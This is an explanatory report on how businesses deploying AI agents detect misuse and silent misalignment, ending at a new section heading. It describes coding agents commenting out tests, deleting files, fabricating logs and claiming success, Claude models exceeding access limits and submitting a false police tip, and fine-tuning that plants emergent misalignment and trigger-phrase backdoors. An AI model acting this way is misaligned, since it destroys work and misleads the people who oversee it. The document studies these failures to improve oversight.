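When someone uses the shop's agent to write fake parcel notices that ask for card numbers, an employee who reads the log sees immediately that the request has nothing to do with bicycle parts. The request stands out less to the provider, which may also serve courier companies and handles many legitimate messages about parcels and fees. Similarly, a question about the dangerous dose of a painkiller is routine in a tool for hospital pharmacists but alarming in a homework app for teenagers, and the deployer knows which of the two it runs.

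Misuse spread across many shops, like a malfunction that occurs rarely, is easier for the provider to notice than for any one shop. A fraudster could ask one shop's agent for a delivery notice, another's for a translation and a third's for a payment reminder. Each shop would see a single odd request, which an employee might attribute to curiosity. The provider could recognize that the requests were related, but only if it had some way to link them.

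### Usage policies and user identifiers

Providers' terms of service make deployers partly responsible for misuse. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers both developers who use its API and the people who use their products. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy* says the current version took effect on November 12, 2026. Deployers must ensure that their agents' actions comply with the policy, and a chatbot that talks to the public must disclose that it is an AI. A qualified person must review the model's recommendations in 11 high-risk areas, including medicine, credit and employment, before anyone receives them as advice or acts on them. Some cases are exempt, such as the approval of an insurance claim.

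The bicycle shop's refunds fall outside those areas, so the shop doesn't need such a reviewer. The policy has no general requirement to keep logs or look for misuse by customers. Anthropic asks users to report outputs they believe are inaccurate, biased or harmful, and it also does its own monitoring. If it suspects a violation, it may warn a customer or slow, limit or end the customer's access. The policy prohibits malicious activity coordinated across several accounts, which a single deployer would have little chance of detecting.

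User identifiers let the deployer and the provider combine what they know. The shop can hash each customer's email address or account number and attach the resulting code to their requests. Hashing always produces the same code from the same input, without revealing the input. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such identifiers because they let OpenAI give deployers more useful feedback about violations. If OpenAI flags a code, the shop can look up the customer and read the rest of their conversations, provided it kept them.

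Identifiers also limit how much one customer's misuse affects other customers. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests receives errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. One persistent customer could therefore shut down the agent for the whole shop, but if the shop sends identifiers, OpenAI can block that customer alone. Similarly, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation over suspected cyberattacks if it sends no identifiers.

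The system has gaps because identifiers are optional and a blocked customer can return under a new email address unless the shop prevents it. If two shops build their codes from their own account numbers, the same fraudster will have a different code at each. OpenAI also cannot currently unblock an identifier, so an innocent customer who triggers a false alarm stays blocked under that code.

The feedback a deployer receives may also lack detail. OpenAI issues safety alerts about agents that may have moved, accessed or destroyed data without permission. Each alert gives a broad category, a description derived from that category, and a request ID. The deployer can use the ID to find the conversation in its own log and work out what happened.

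OpenAI currently says it blocks individual identifiers in response to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. A request for a fake parcel notice is unlikely to trigger a block, so the shop may have to detect that request itself.

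## Misaligned behaviour that passes ordinary tests

Misaligned behaviour can follow an ordinary request and end in what looks like a finished job, whereas a request for a fake parcel notice at least looks odd in a bicycle shop's log. If the shop's agent falsely promises a refund to get a case closed, the software doesn't print an error as it would in a crash, so someone has to compare the agent's message with the payment records to see the failure.

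A task's result can look right even when the model did something unwanted along the way or gave a false account of what it did.

### Flattery, false success and unrequested changes

Suppose a customer writes that the brake pads have a millimetre of material left and will surely last another season, and a flattering agent agrees. The same agent passes the shop's test because the test asks a neutral question, "When should I replace my pads?", which the agent answers correctly. The programmers could look for flattery by asking the question as two customers, one who hopes the pads are fine and one who suspects they are worn, and comparing the answers.

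False claims of success and unrequested changes matter most when a model can act as well as talk. For example, the shop's programmers might ask a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on their computers, to fix the refund calculation because it is failing a test. The agent could switch off the test and report that the calculation now works. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a similar case in which a real agent removed an error by turning the faulty validation code into comments, which a computer ignores, and leaving notes to finish the work later.

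The agent could also repair the calculation properly but "tidy" the bookkeeper's quarterly export as well. The refund test would pass, and the shop would not learn of the change until the end of the quarter.

An agent might do any of this because its training rewarded passing tests, or because it lost track of an instruction in a long session. The first cause fits the definition of misalignment better. Al Hasan and Biswas use words such as "deception" to describe patterns in an agent's output and make no claim about its intent.

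### Counting what nobody asked for

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, measured how often coding agents overstep routine tasks. They took 1,823 functions from 115 software projects and built about 7,400 small jobs from the projects' code. The jobs include writing a missing function, deleting a file, moving a function to another file, and running and testing a function. An agent violates a boundary if it does something the job did not call for, such as altering code it should have left alone, creating or deleting other files, or installing software needlessly. It also commits a violation if it acts without reading the files the job depends on, or reads files it does not need. One of the benchmark's 11 measures is whether the agent did the job.

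Software makes some of these measurements by comparing the code with a correct version and the project's files with the originals. Four measures depend on the log of the agent's actions, so a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads the log and judges these measures. To check this judge, three people labelled each of 200 runs. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 96.5% of the time on file reading and 92.5% on changes to the computing environment, but only 72% on whether the agent had done the job. High agreement can also be misleading when a fault is rare. If 1 run in 50 contains the fault, a judge that never reports it agrees with people 98% of the time.

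The paper's most striking figure, that agents failed to read the right files in up to 98.5% of cases, comes from the agent framework Agno running Gemini 2.5 Flash on the jobs that involved running or testing a function. But this combination also failed to do 97.5% of those jobs, so checking the results would have caught nearly all its bad runs. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of hidden violations because it almost always did what it was asked. The table shows the percentage of its runs with each problem.

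| Problem | Writing code | Managing files | Running and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job not done | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Needed files unread, or unneeded files read | 23.0 | 18.5 | 73.5 |
| Unrequested files created | 4.7 | 2.0 | 79.0 |
| Existing code or its description altered | 2.2 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Unrelated files modified | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Files deleted without a request | 0.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
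| Computing environment changed needlessly | 9.8 | 11.0 | 28.0 |

In the last column, Claude Code left the job undone in 1 of 200 runs but created unrequested files in about 158. The judge is weakest at the kind of assessment the first row requires, so the true share of unfinished jobs may be higher. Some violations also matter more than others, since deleting a file that another program needs is worse than leaving behind a test script.

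A check of the final result misses these violations because it covers only what the programmer asked for. If the shop asks an agent to move the refund function, the programmers will test refunds but not the bookkeeper's export, because they have no reason to think the agent touched it. Ordinary version-control software can list every file that changed, which would reveal the altered export, but software installed elsewhere on the computer may not appear in that list. If an agent runs a function without reading its code, the files may show no trace of this, so only the log of the agent's actions would show the omission.

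The software around a model also strongly affects how it behaves. On the running and testing jobs, GPT-5 changed the environment needlessly in 2.5% of runs in the smolagents framework and 16.5% in OpenHands. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 11% and 53%. Do and colleagues trace part of the problem to OpenHands' file tool, which has write permission even when the job requires only reading. A deployer therefore can't rely on a test of the same model in someone else's software.

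Most deployers would probably respond by adding a rule to the agent's instructions. Do and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using rules such as "inspect the relevant files first". The average rate across all 11 measures rose slightly in smolagents, from 12.8% to 13.0%, and fell in OpenHands, from 18.2% to 17.0%. The agents also left more jobs unfinished in both. Giving the agent a few narrow tools chosen for each job, along with matching guidelines, worked better and reduced the averages to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands. One tool could edit a single function and nothing else in the file.

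These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have quite different rates. The jobs were also short. An agent that works for a day on a large project has many more chances to change something it wasn't asked to change, and the person who checks its work has more to read.

### What users of coding tools reported

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public reports filed by users, from the pages of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which issues described safety failures, narrowing the set to 789 candidates. People then read those and confirmed 547. All the failures occurred in ordinary work, without an attacker.

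The most common type was the violation of an explicit instruction, in 221 incidents (40.4%). Agents destroyed data or code in 134 (24.5%) and got around access restrictions in 100 (18.3%). Three further types concern what the agent told its user:

- In 86 incidents (15.7%), the agent claimed without evidence to have done or investigated something.
- In 53 (9.7%), it also produced false evidence, such as an invented log.
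- In 50 (9.1%), it confidently presented flawed or unchecked work as sound.

One incident can belong to several types, so the share of incidents in which the agent misled its user in at least one of these ways is between 15.7%, if the types overlap completely, and 34.6%, if they don't overlap at all.

In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the differences were still there. A developer who relied on the agent's summary would have looked for the fault elsewhere.

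Another agent said nothing false but failed to mention a high cost. A developer asked it to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and it chose a database that cost $375 a month without warning the developer. The services worked, and the developer discovered the problem six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30. Testing whether the database worked would not have revealed the problem, but a spending alert might have done so in the first month.

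Al Hasan and Biswas do not give an overall rate of silent failure, and complaints could hardly provide one, since users who believed a false report had no reason to complain. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents high or critical, but the collection favours severe cases because users have less reason to complain about trivial faults. Because nobody knows how many sessions went well, the figures can't show how often an agent misleads its user.

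The shop's programmers are much like the people who filed these issues, at least when they use a coding agent. The evidence applies less directly to the agent that answers customers, but that agent can also report an action it never took. Because the shop's own software carries out every refund, the programmers can check for this by searching for conversations in which the agent reports a refund that the software has no record of. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise recommend that coding tools tie an agent's claims to records of what it did.

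### How fine-tuning can cause misalignment

The agents in these studies misbehaved without further training by the people who used them, but a deployer can also introduce misalignment by fine-tuning a model on its own data. Suppose the bicycle shop fine-tunes a model on several thousand old chats, many of them with a salesman who praised every customer's choice and always recommended the most expensive pads. The model will probably learn to do the same. The programmers could have predicted this by reading the chats.

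Emergent misalignment is harder to predict. It occurs when training on a narrow set of harmful examples changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended dangerous acts or declared that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

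Two variations of the experiment are especially relevant to deployers. In one, users in the training data said the insecure code was for a computer-security class, and the broad misalignment disappeared. In the other, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request, and the resulting model gave misaligned answers only when a question included that phrase.

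*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad but uneven, since a fine-tuned model may be badly misaligned on one test question and much less so on another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of this unevenness is predictable. The closer a test question was to the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more "evil" the answers tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that answers always became less evil as distance increased.

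A firm that uses a model through an API cannot make this measurement, but it can roughly apply the idea by starting with test questions that resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues also found that the format of the training data changed the effect considerably, and that no single internal direction of misalignment carried over from one fine-tuned model to another. A warning signal developed on one model may therefore not work on another.

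None of this work measures how well a deployer's routine tests detect emergent misalignment, but the experiments suggest that such tests could miss it. Deployers usually test a fine-tuned model on examples held back from the fine-tuning data. If those examples contain the same fault as the rest of the data, the model scores well by repeating it. Questions with one short correct answer, such as the length of the return period, probably reveal little too, because a model can correctly answer "30 days" and still give a customer dangerous advice.

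Open questions are more promising. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, ten answers would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one misaligned answer. But the 20% rate is for questions the researchers selected. The rate for ordinary customers' questions might be much lower, and the shop would then need many more answers to detect the problem. The shop should also ask the original model, before fine-tuning, the same questions. If only the fine-tuned model gives bad advice, the training data is the likely cause.

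Even a long list of open questions can miss misalignment that depends on a trigger, and the shop's model might have a trigger that nobody there knows about. If all the bad chats came from the one salesman, and all his customers had first clicked a "talk to sales" button that added a line to their message, the model might behave badly only when that line is present. Tests made from complete customer messages would include the line, which would be missing from tests the programmers typed themselves.

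It isn't clear how often this happens to ordinary firms. The experiments used datasets full of harmful examples, while an ordinary firm's data, such as a few thousand sales chats with some bad advice, would be much milder. Most of Yaron's respondents also had no fine-tuning in their products, so the risk concerns a minority of deployers.

### Eighty-one days at a leading laboratory

Anthropic trains its own models and keeps large archives of what they do in tests, yet it too has been slow to find some misaligned behaviour. On July 18, 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information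 about a case. Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune does not say how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed.

The exercise required completing a task on a web page, and filling in a form met that requirement, so a test that counted completed tasks could have recorded a success. The police also had a trace of the failure, but their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so they did not know about it until Anthropic called.

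Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. It describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An evaluator who saw only the completed task would have little reason to look for the restriction. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

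Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, including the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across that set only in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

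Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. A shop with 1,000 conversations a month could have its staff read every one, though they would still have to check the agent's claims against the shop's own records.

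## How well people review work that looks correct

Suppose an employee of the bicycle shop reads all 1,000 of a month's conversations with the payment records open beside them. Ten contain a failure, and most of those ten look as polite and complete as the other 990. Psychologists have studied work like this since the 1940s and have found that people miss errors because their attention falls over time, because the errors are rare, and because an automated aid has not flagged a problem. All three can affect someone whose skills are intact, so they differ from the long-term loss of skill.

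### Attention, rarity and automation bias

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals. Mackworth had participants watch a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive throughout the test.

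Researchers still disagree about what declines. Suppose the shop's employee has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% in the morning, but detects only 50% of failures by the afternoon. Signal detection theory measures her ability to tell failures from sound work as d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. In the morning, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. If her ability stays the same but she wants stronger evidence before she flags anything, her false-alarm rate falls to about 2.9%. If her ability drops, her false-alarm rate might stay at 5% while d′ falls to 1.64. If she stops paying attention during one conversation in six, both rates fall by a sixth, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.2%.

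These explanations predict about 5, 9, and 7 or 8 false alarms respectively on 180 sound conversations, so one afternoon's work would hardly show which is right. Klein and Feltmate describe the same difficulty in the research, where false alarms are often rare. The answer matters to the shop because an employee who has become too cautious could be told to pass on doubtful cases, while one who is daydreaming probably needs a break.

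People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had participants search images of baggage for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signal in earlier vigilance experiments was brief, whereas a baggage image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on. An employee reading a log can also take as long as she likes, while a programmer watching an agent's commands scroll past is closer to the participants in the vigilance experiments.

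Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though rarity may not account for all of those misses. It also describes several remedies that failed in the laboratory, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. An early explanation was that when targets are rare, searchers become biased towards answering "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that their minds wander from the task more often then.

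An employee who catches 60% of failures when one conversation in ten contains a failure may therefore catch a smaller share when only one in a hundred does. The shop can't estimate how much smaller from the experiments, because finding a false promise in a paragraph is a different task from finding a weapon in a picture.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it does not flag. In the classic 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did simulated flight tasks that included watching gauges, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations when the gauges contradicted them.

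A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about the bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. When a deployer's reviewers look for silent failures, they mostly have to notice what the model missed.

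### Thirty-six programmers and an agent's code

A passing test can have the same effect as a silent aid. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people who each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Participants could read the agent's code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit a function only after it had passed checks they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

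The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it was wrong and visibly failed the checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Nine of 12 participants caught the fault. In another task, the agent had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Only one of 12 participants caught that fault. When detection rates differ this much between faults, the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose to plant.

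Each participant did three tasks, saw the results, and then did three more. The table shows how far they got with the silent defects.

| Stage reached | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 33 (91.7%) | 32 (91.4%) |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 (50.0%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 15 (41.7%) | 20 (57.1%) |
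| Recognised the defect | 11 (30.6%) | 19 (54.3%) |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

Almost all participants made an extra check in both rounds, so few of the misses were due to laziness. Many of the checks were too general, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced an output that showed the fault but didn't realize what it meant.

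Participants improved in the second round mostly by targeting their checks better and interpreting the results better. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks in the first round, failed one, and concluded that the questions might contain a trap. The second-round rate therefore comes from people who had just learned that the agent's code can pass the checks and still be wrong. A deployer's staff rarely find out that quickly, if at all, whether their reviews were right, so the first-round rate is probably the better guide to ordinary review.

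Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they resolved. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. So a manager at the shop would learn little from asking "Are you sure?" and somewhat more from asking whether the programmer had checked this change more carefully than usual.

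Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, which fits with reading and thinking, though the researchers could not observe either directly.

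Python beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend is what one would expect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Perhaps using agents a lot teaches people how to get work out of them more than how to find faults in that work. This is a reason for deployers to give the review to whoever knows the subject best, even if that person rarely uses AI.

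The participants were paid volunteers aged 19 to 35 who did short exercises in a laboratory while wearing eye-tracking glasses. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. A programmer whose employer would lose money from a missed fault might check more carefully. But four of the six tasks contained a fault, and research on rare targets suggests that people are worse at finding faults when they are scarce.

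### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected an obvious failure to make people check the agent's next task more carefully. Participants caught silent defects in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when the obvious failure came immediately before, and in 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between.

The 9.1% rate comes from 11 tasks done by only six people, and two more catches would have raised it to 27%. The order of the conditions also complicates the comparison. Each participant met them in the same order in both rounds, so everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects that came before the round's visible failure (38.9%) and after it (40%). The difference between the 50% and the 9.1% remained after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

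The pattern agrees with what people said in 12 interviews before the experiment. One person said they were "snapped" back to attention when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If the pattern is real, a glaring error on Monday may improve the shop's reviews that afternoon but have very little effect by Thursday.

### Approving code and approving actions

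A programmer who works with a coding agent often has to judge its actions as well as its code. The agent stops and asks permission to run a command, open a file or contact another service. If the programmer approves the wrong request, the agent might delete data or read a password, and the finished code would show no sign of it.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action. About 64% often approved at least one type without close review. This share was only slightly lower among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). A survey of this size can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

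Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the approval habit came first. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed files approved several risky types of action less freely, perhaps because a comparison gives them something specific to check.

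The answers are self-reports from people who chose to take part, and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions as incomplete, careless, duplicate or otherwise suspect. Still, 63% of the respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, so the survey at least shows that many developers use a safeguard they often give little attention to.

One reason people miss failures is the number of requests they have to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests in its coding tool. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review them carefully. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.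 The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

That fall resembles the decline Mackworth found, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers also worked on a project that wasn't theirs, in an environment made for the study. Anthropic has an interest in the result too, because it published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests. Willison, who has no such interest, accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real" but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

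Fatigue explains only some failures of review, because even a well-rested expert couldn't judge some requests from the information shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request lacked information the user needed. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the code will do.

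People push back much more when they can understand what they are approving. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The two figures measure different things, since a user may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach. Still, a plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, the most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command.

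*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust, and that this is a problem for tools that learn what to permit from users' past decisions. If a tired user keeps approving requests, such a tool could stop asking for approval.

### What reviewers and users do in real projects

Records of real work avoid the artificial setting of an experiment but seldom show which work was faulty. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from coding agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their records to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

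Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approvals and the fall in comments better than well-founded trust does. They argue that if reviewers were only becoming more trusting, they would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before. Better code would also produce both trends, however, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to comment on. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during roughly the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. But the agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code, so it remains unclear whether reviewers were missing more faults or there were fewer to find.

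Experienced users of coding agents seem to give them more autonomy than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between two user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

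This is the best evidence that people who stop approving every action may still be supervising, but it doesn't show how well they supervise. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users notice these problems as they happen, but a silent defect gives them no reason to interrupt. The data also predate August 2026, when Anthropic began to make automated approval the default for many users, so those users no longer have to choose to stop approving each action.

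*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. A language model classified which messages were pushback, and people who volunteer to publish their sessions may be unusually engaged. Even so, these users clearly did not accept whatever the agent gave them.

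Users who often push back on an agent may still miss its silent failures. In 41% of sessions in the same data, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, a practice Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. These users pushed back about as often as the others, but a security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines of their code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. The agent may not be the whole cause, because the two groups may have been building different kinds of software. But a user can correct an agent every other turn about page layout and never check how it handles passwords.

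### When skipping a check is sensible

Many people who skip checks would say they do so on purpose, because checking everything would use up the time the agent saves and most mistakes do little harm. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work and skipped the rest. Wu and colleagues accept that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Anthropic's data also offer some support, since only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its API appeared to be irreversible. However, Claude made that assessment and could not see everything Anthropic's customers had built.

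The argument is sound within limits, which simple arithmetic can show. A check is worth making if p × d × L exceeds the cost of the check, where p is the chance of a failure, d is the reviewer's detection rate and L is the loss that catching the failure would prevent. Suppose reading a conversation costs the shop €1 of an employee's time, 1% of conversations contain a failure and the employee catches 60% of those failures. Reading every conversation then pays only if the average failure costs more than about €167. If a mistaken promise about brake pads costs €20, the shop is right to leave most conversations unread.

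For a command that could wipe out the order records, a loss of €50,000, the same €1 check is worth its cost if the chance that the command is destructive is more than 1 in 30,000. If a tired reviewer catches only 5% of such commands, the chance has to exceed 1 in 2,500. Checks are worth less when reviewers miss more, which is a good reason to drop the hundredth permission request of the day. The order records would still need protection, which the shop could provide by removing the agent's access to them, for example.

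If developers skipped checks because they had weighed the risks, how much they checked would depend mainly on the stakes. The survey of 203 developers gives only weak signs of that. Fewer developers often approved the reading of passwords and other sensitive files without close review (21%) than access to the internet and outside services (36%), as expected if stakes mattered. But differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security explained only 2.1%. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did, though some may have had other protections in place. These answers seem to reflect habit more than a weighing of risks.

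A sensible delegator also knows what nobody has checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a participant who had decided that a task didn't deserve much effort could have reported a confidence of 2 out of 5 when handing it over. Most of those who missed a defect reported a 4 or 5, so they apparently believed they had done enough. That belief is more dangerous than the skipped check because nobody then has a reason to look again.

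The arithmetic also depends on p, the agent's failure rate, which a deployer can't estimate without checking some of the agent's work. An old estimate may no longer hold, since the provider can change the model without notice. Being able to undo a mistake isn't enough if nobody notices it. The developer whose agent chose an overpriced database could have cancelled it at any time, but took six months to notice the cost.

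The bicycle shop might reasonably leave the agent's answers about opening hours unread, read a few dozen other conversations picked at random each month, and have a person approve every refund over €100. If its log marks the remaining conversations "unread" rather than "approved", an employee investigating a complaint will know that nobody has looked at them.

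## Skills that fade and skills that never form

Rest helps a tired reviewer, but it doesn't give people a skill they have lost or never had. After the bicycle shop's agent has answered customers for three years, even well-rested staff may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

Skill loss is the decline of an ability a person once had, through lack of practice. Newcomers who work with AI from the start may never acquire the ability at all. To demonstrate skill loss, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI. To show that a skill failed to form, they have to compare beginners who learned with AI to beginners who learned without it. In both cases the useful measure is unaided detection, the rate at which a person detects model failures without the usual automated help.

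The newcomer's problem better describes most people who build on an API, since few of Yaron's respondents had jobs close to training models. Deployers can lose the skills they do have, such as debugging code or knowing the product's field, but younger ones may lack some of these too. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) cites interviews with developers aged 16 to 25 who used AI in 70–80% of their programming activities.

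### Bainbridge's irony

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. A company automates the routine part of a job and keeps a person to supervise the machine and step in when it fails. But that person needed the routine work as practice for stepping in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, as a result, the more the system can do, the less prepared its operator is when intervention matters most.

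Bainbridge also distinguished between losing a skill and never having it. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but she warned that later operators would not have that experience. The employee who reads the bicycle shop's log today knows the 30-day limit because she spent years answering customers herself, which her successor may never have done.

### Pilots who noticed the fault but didn't check it

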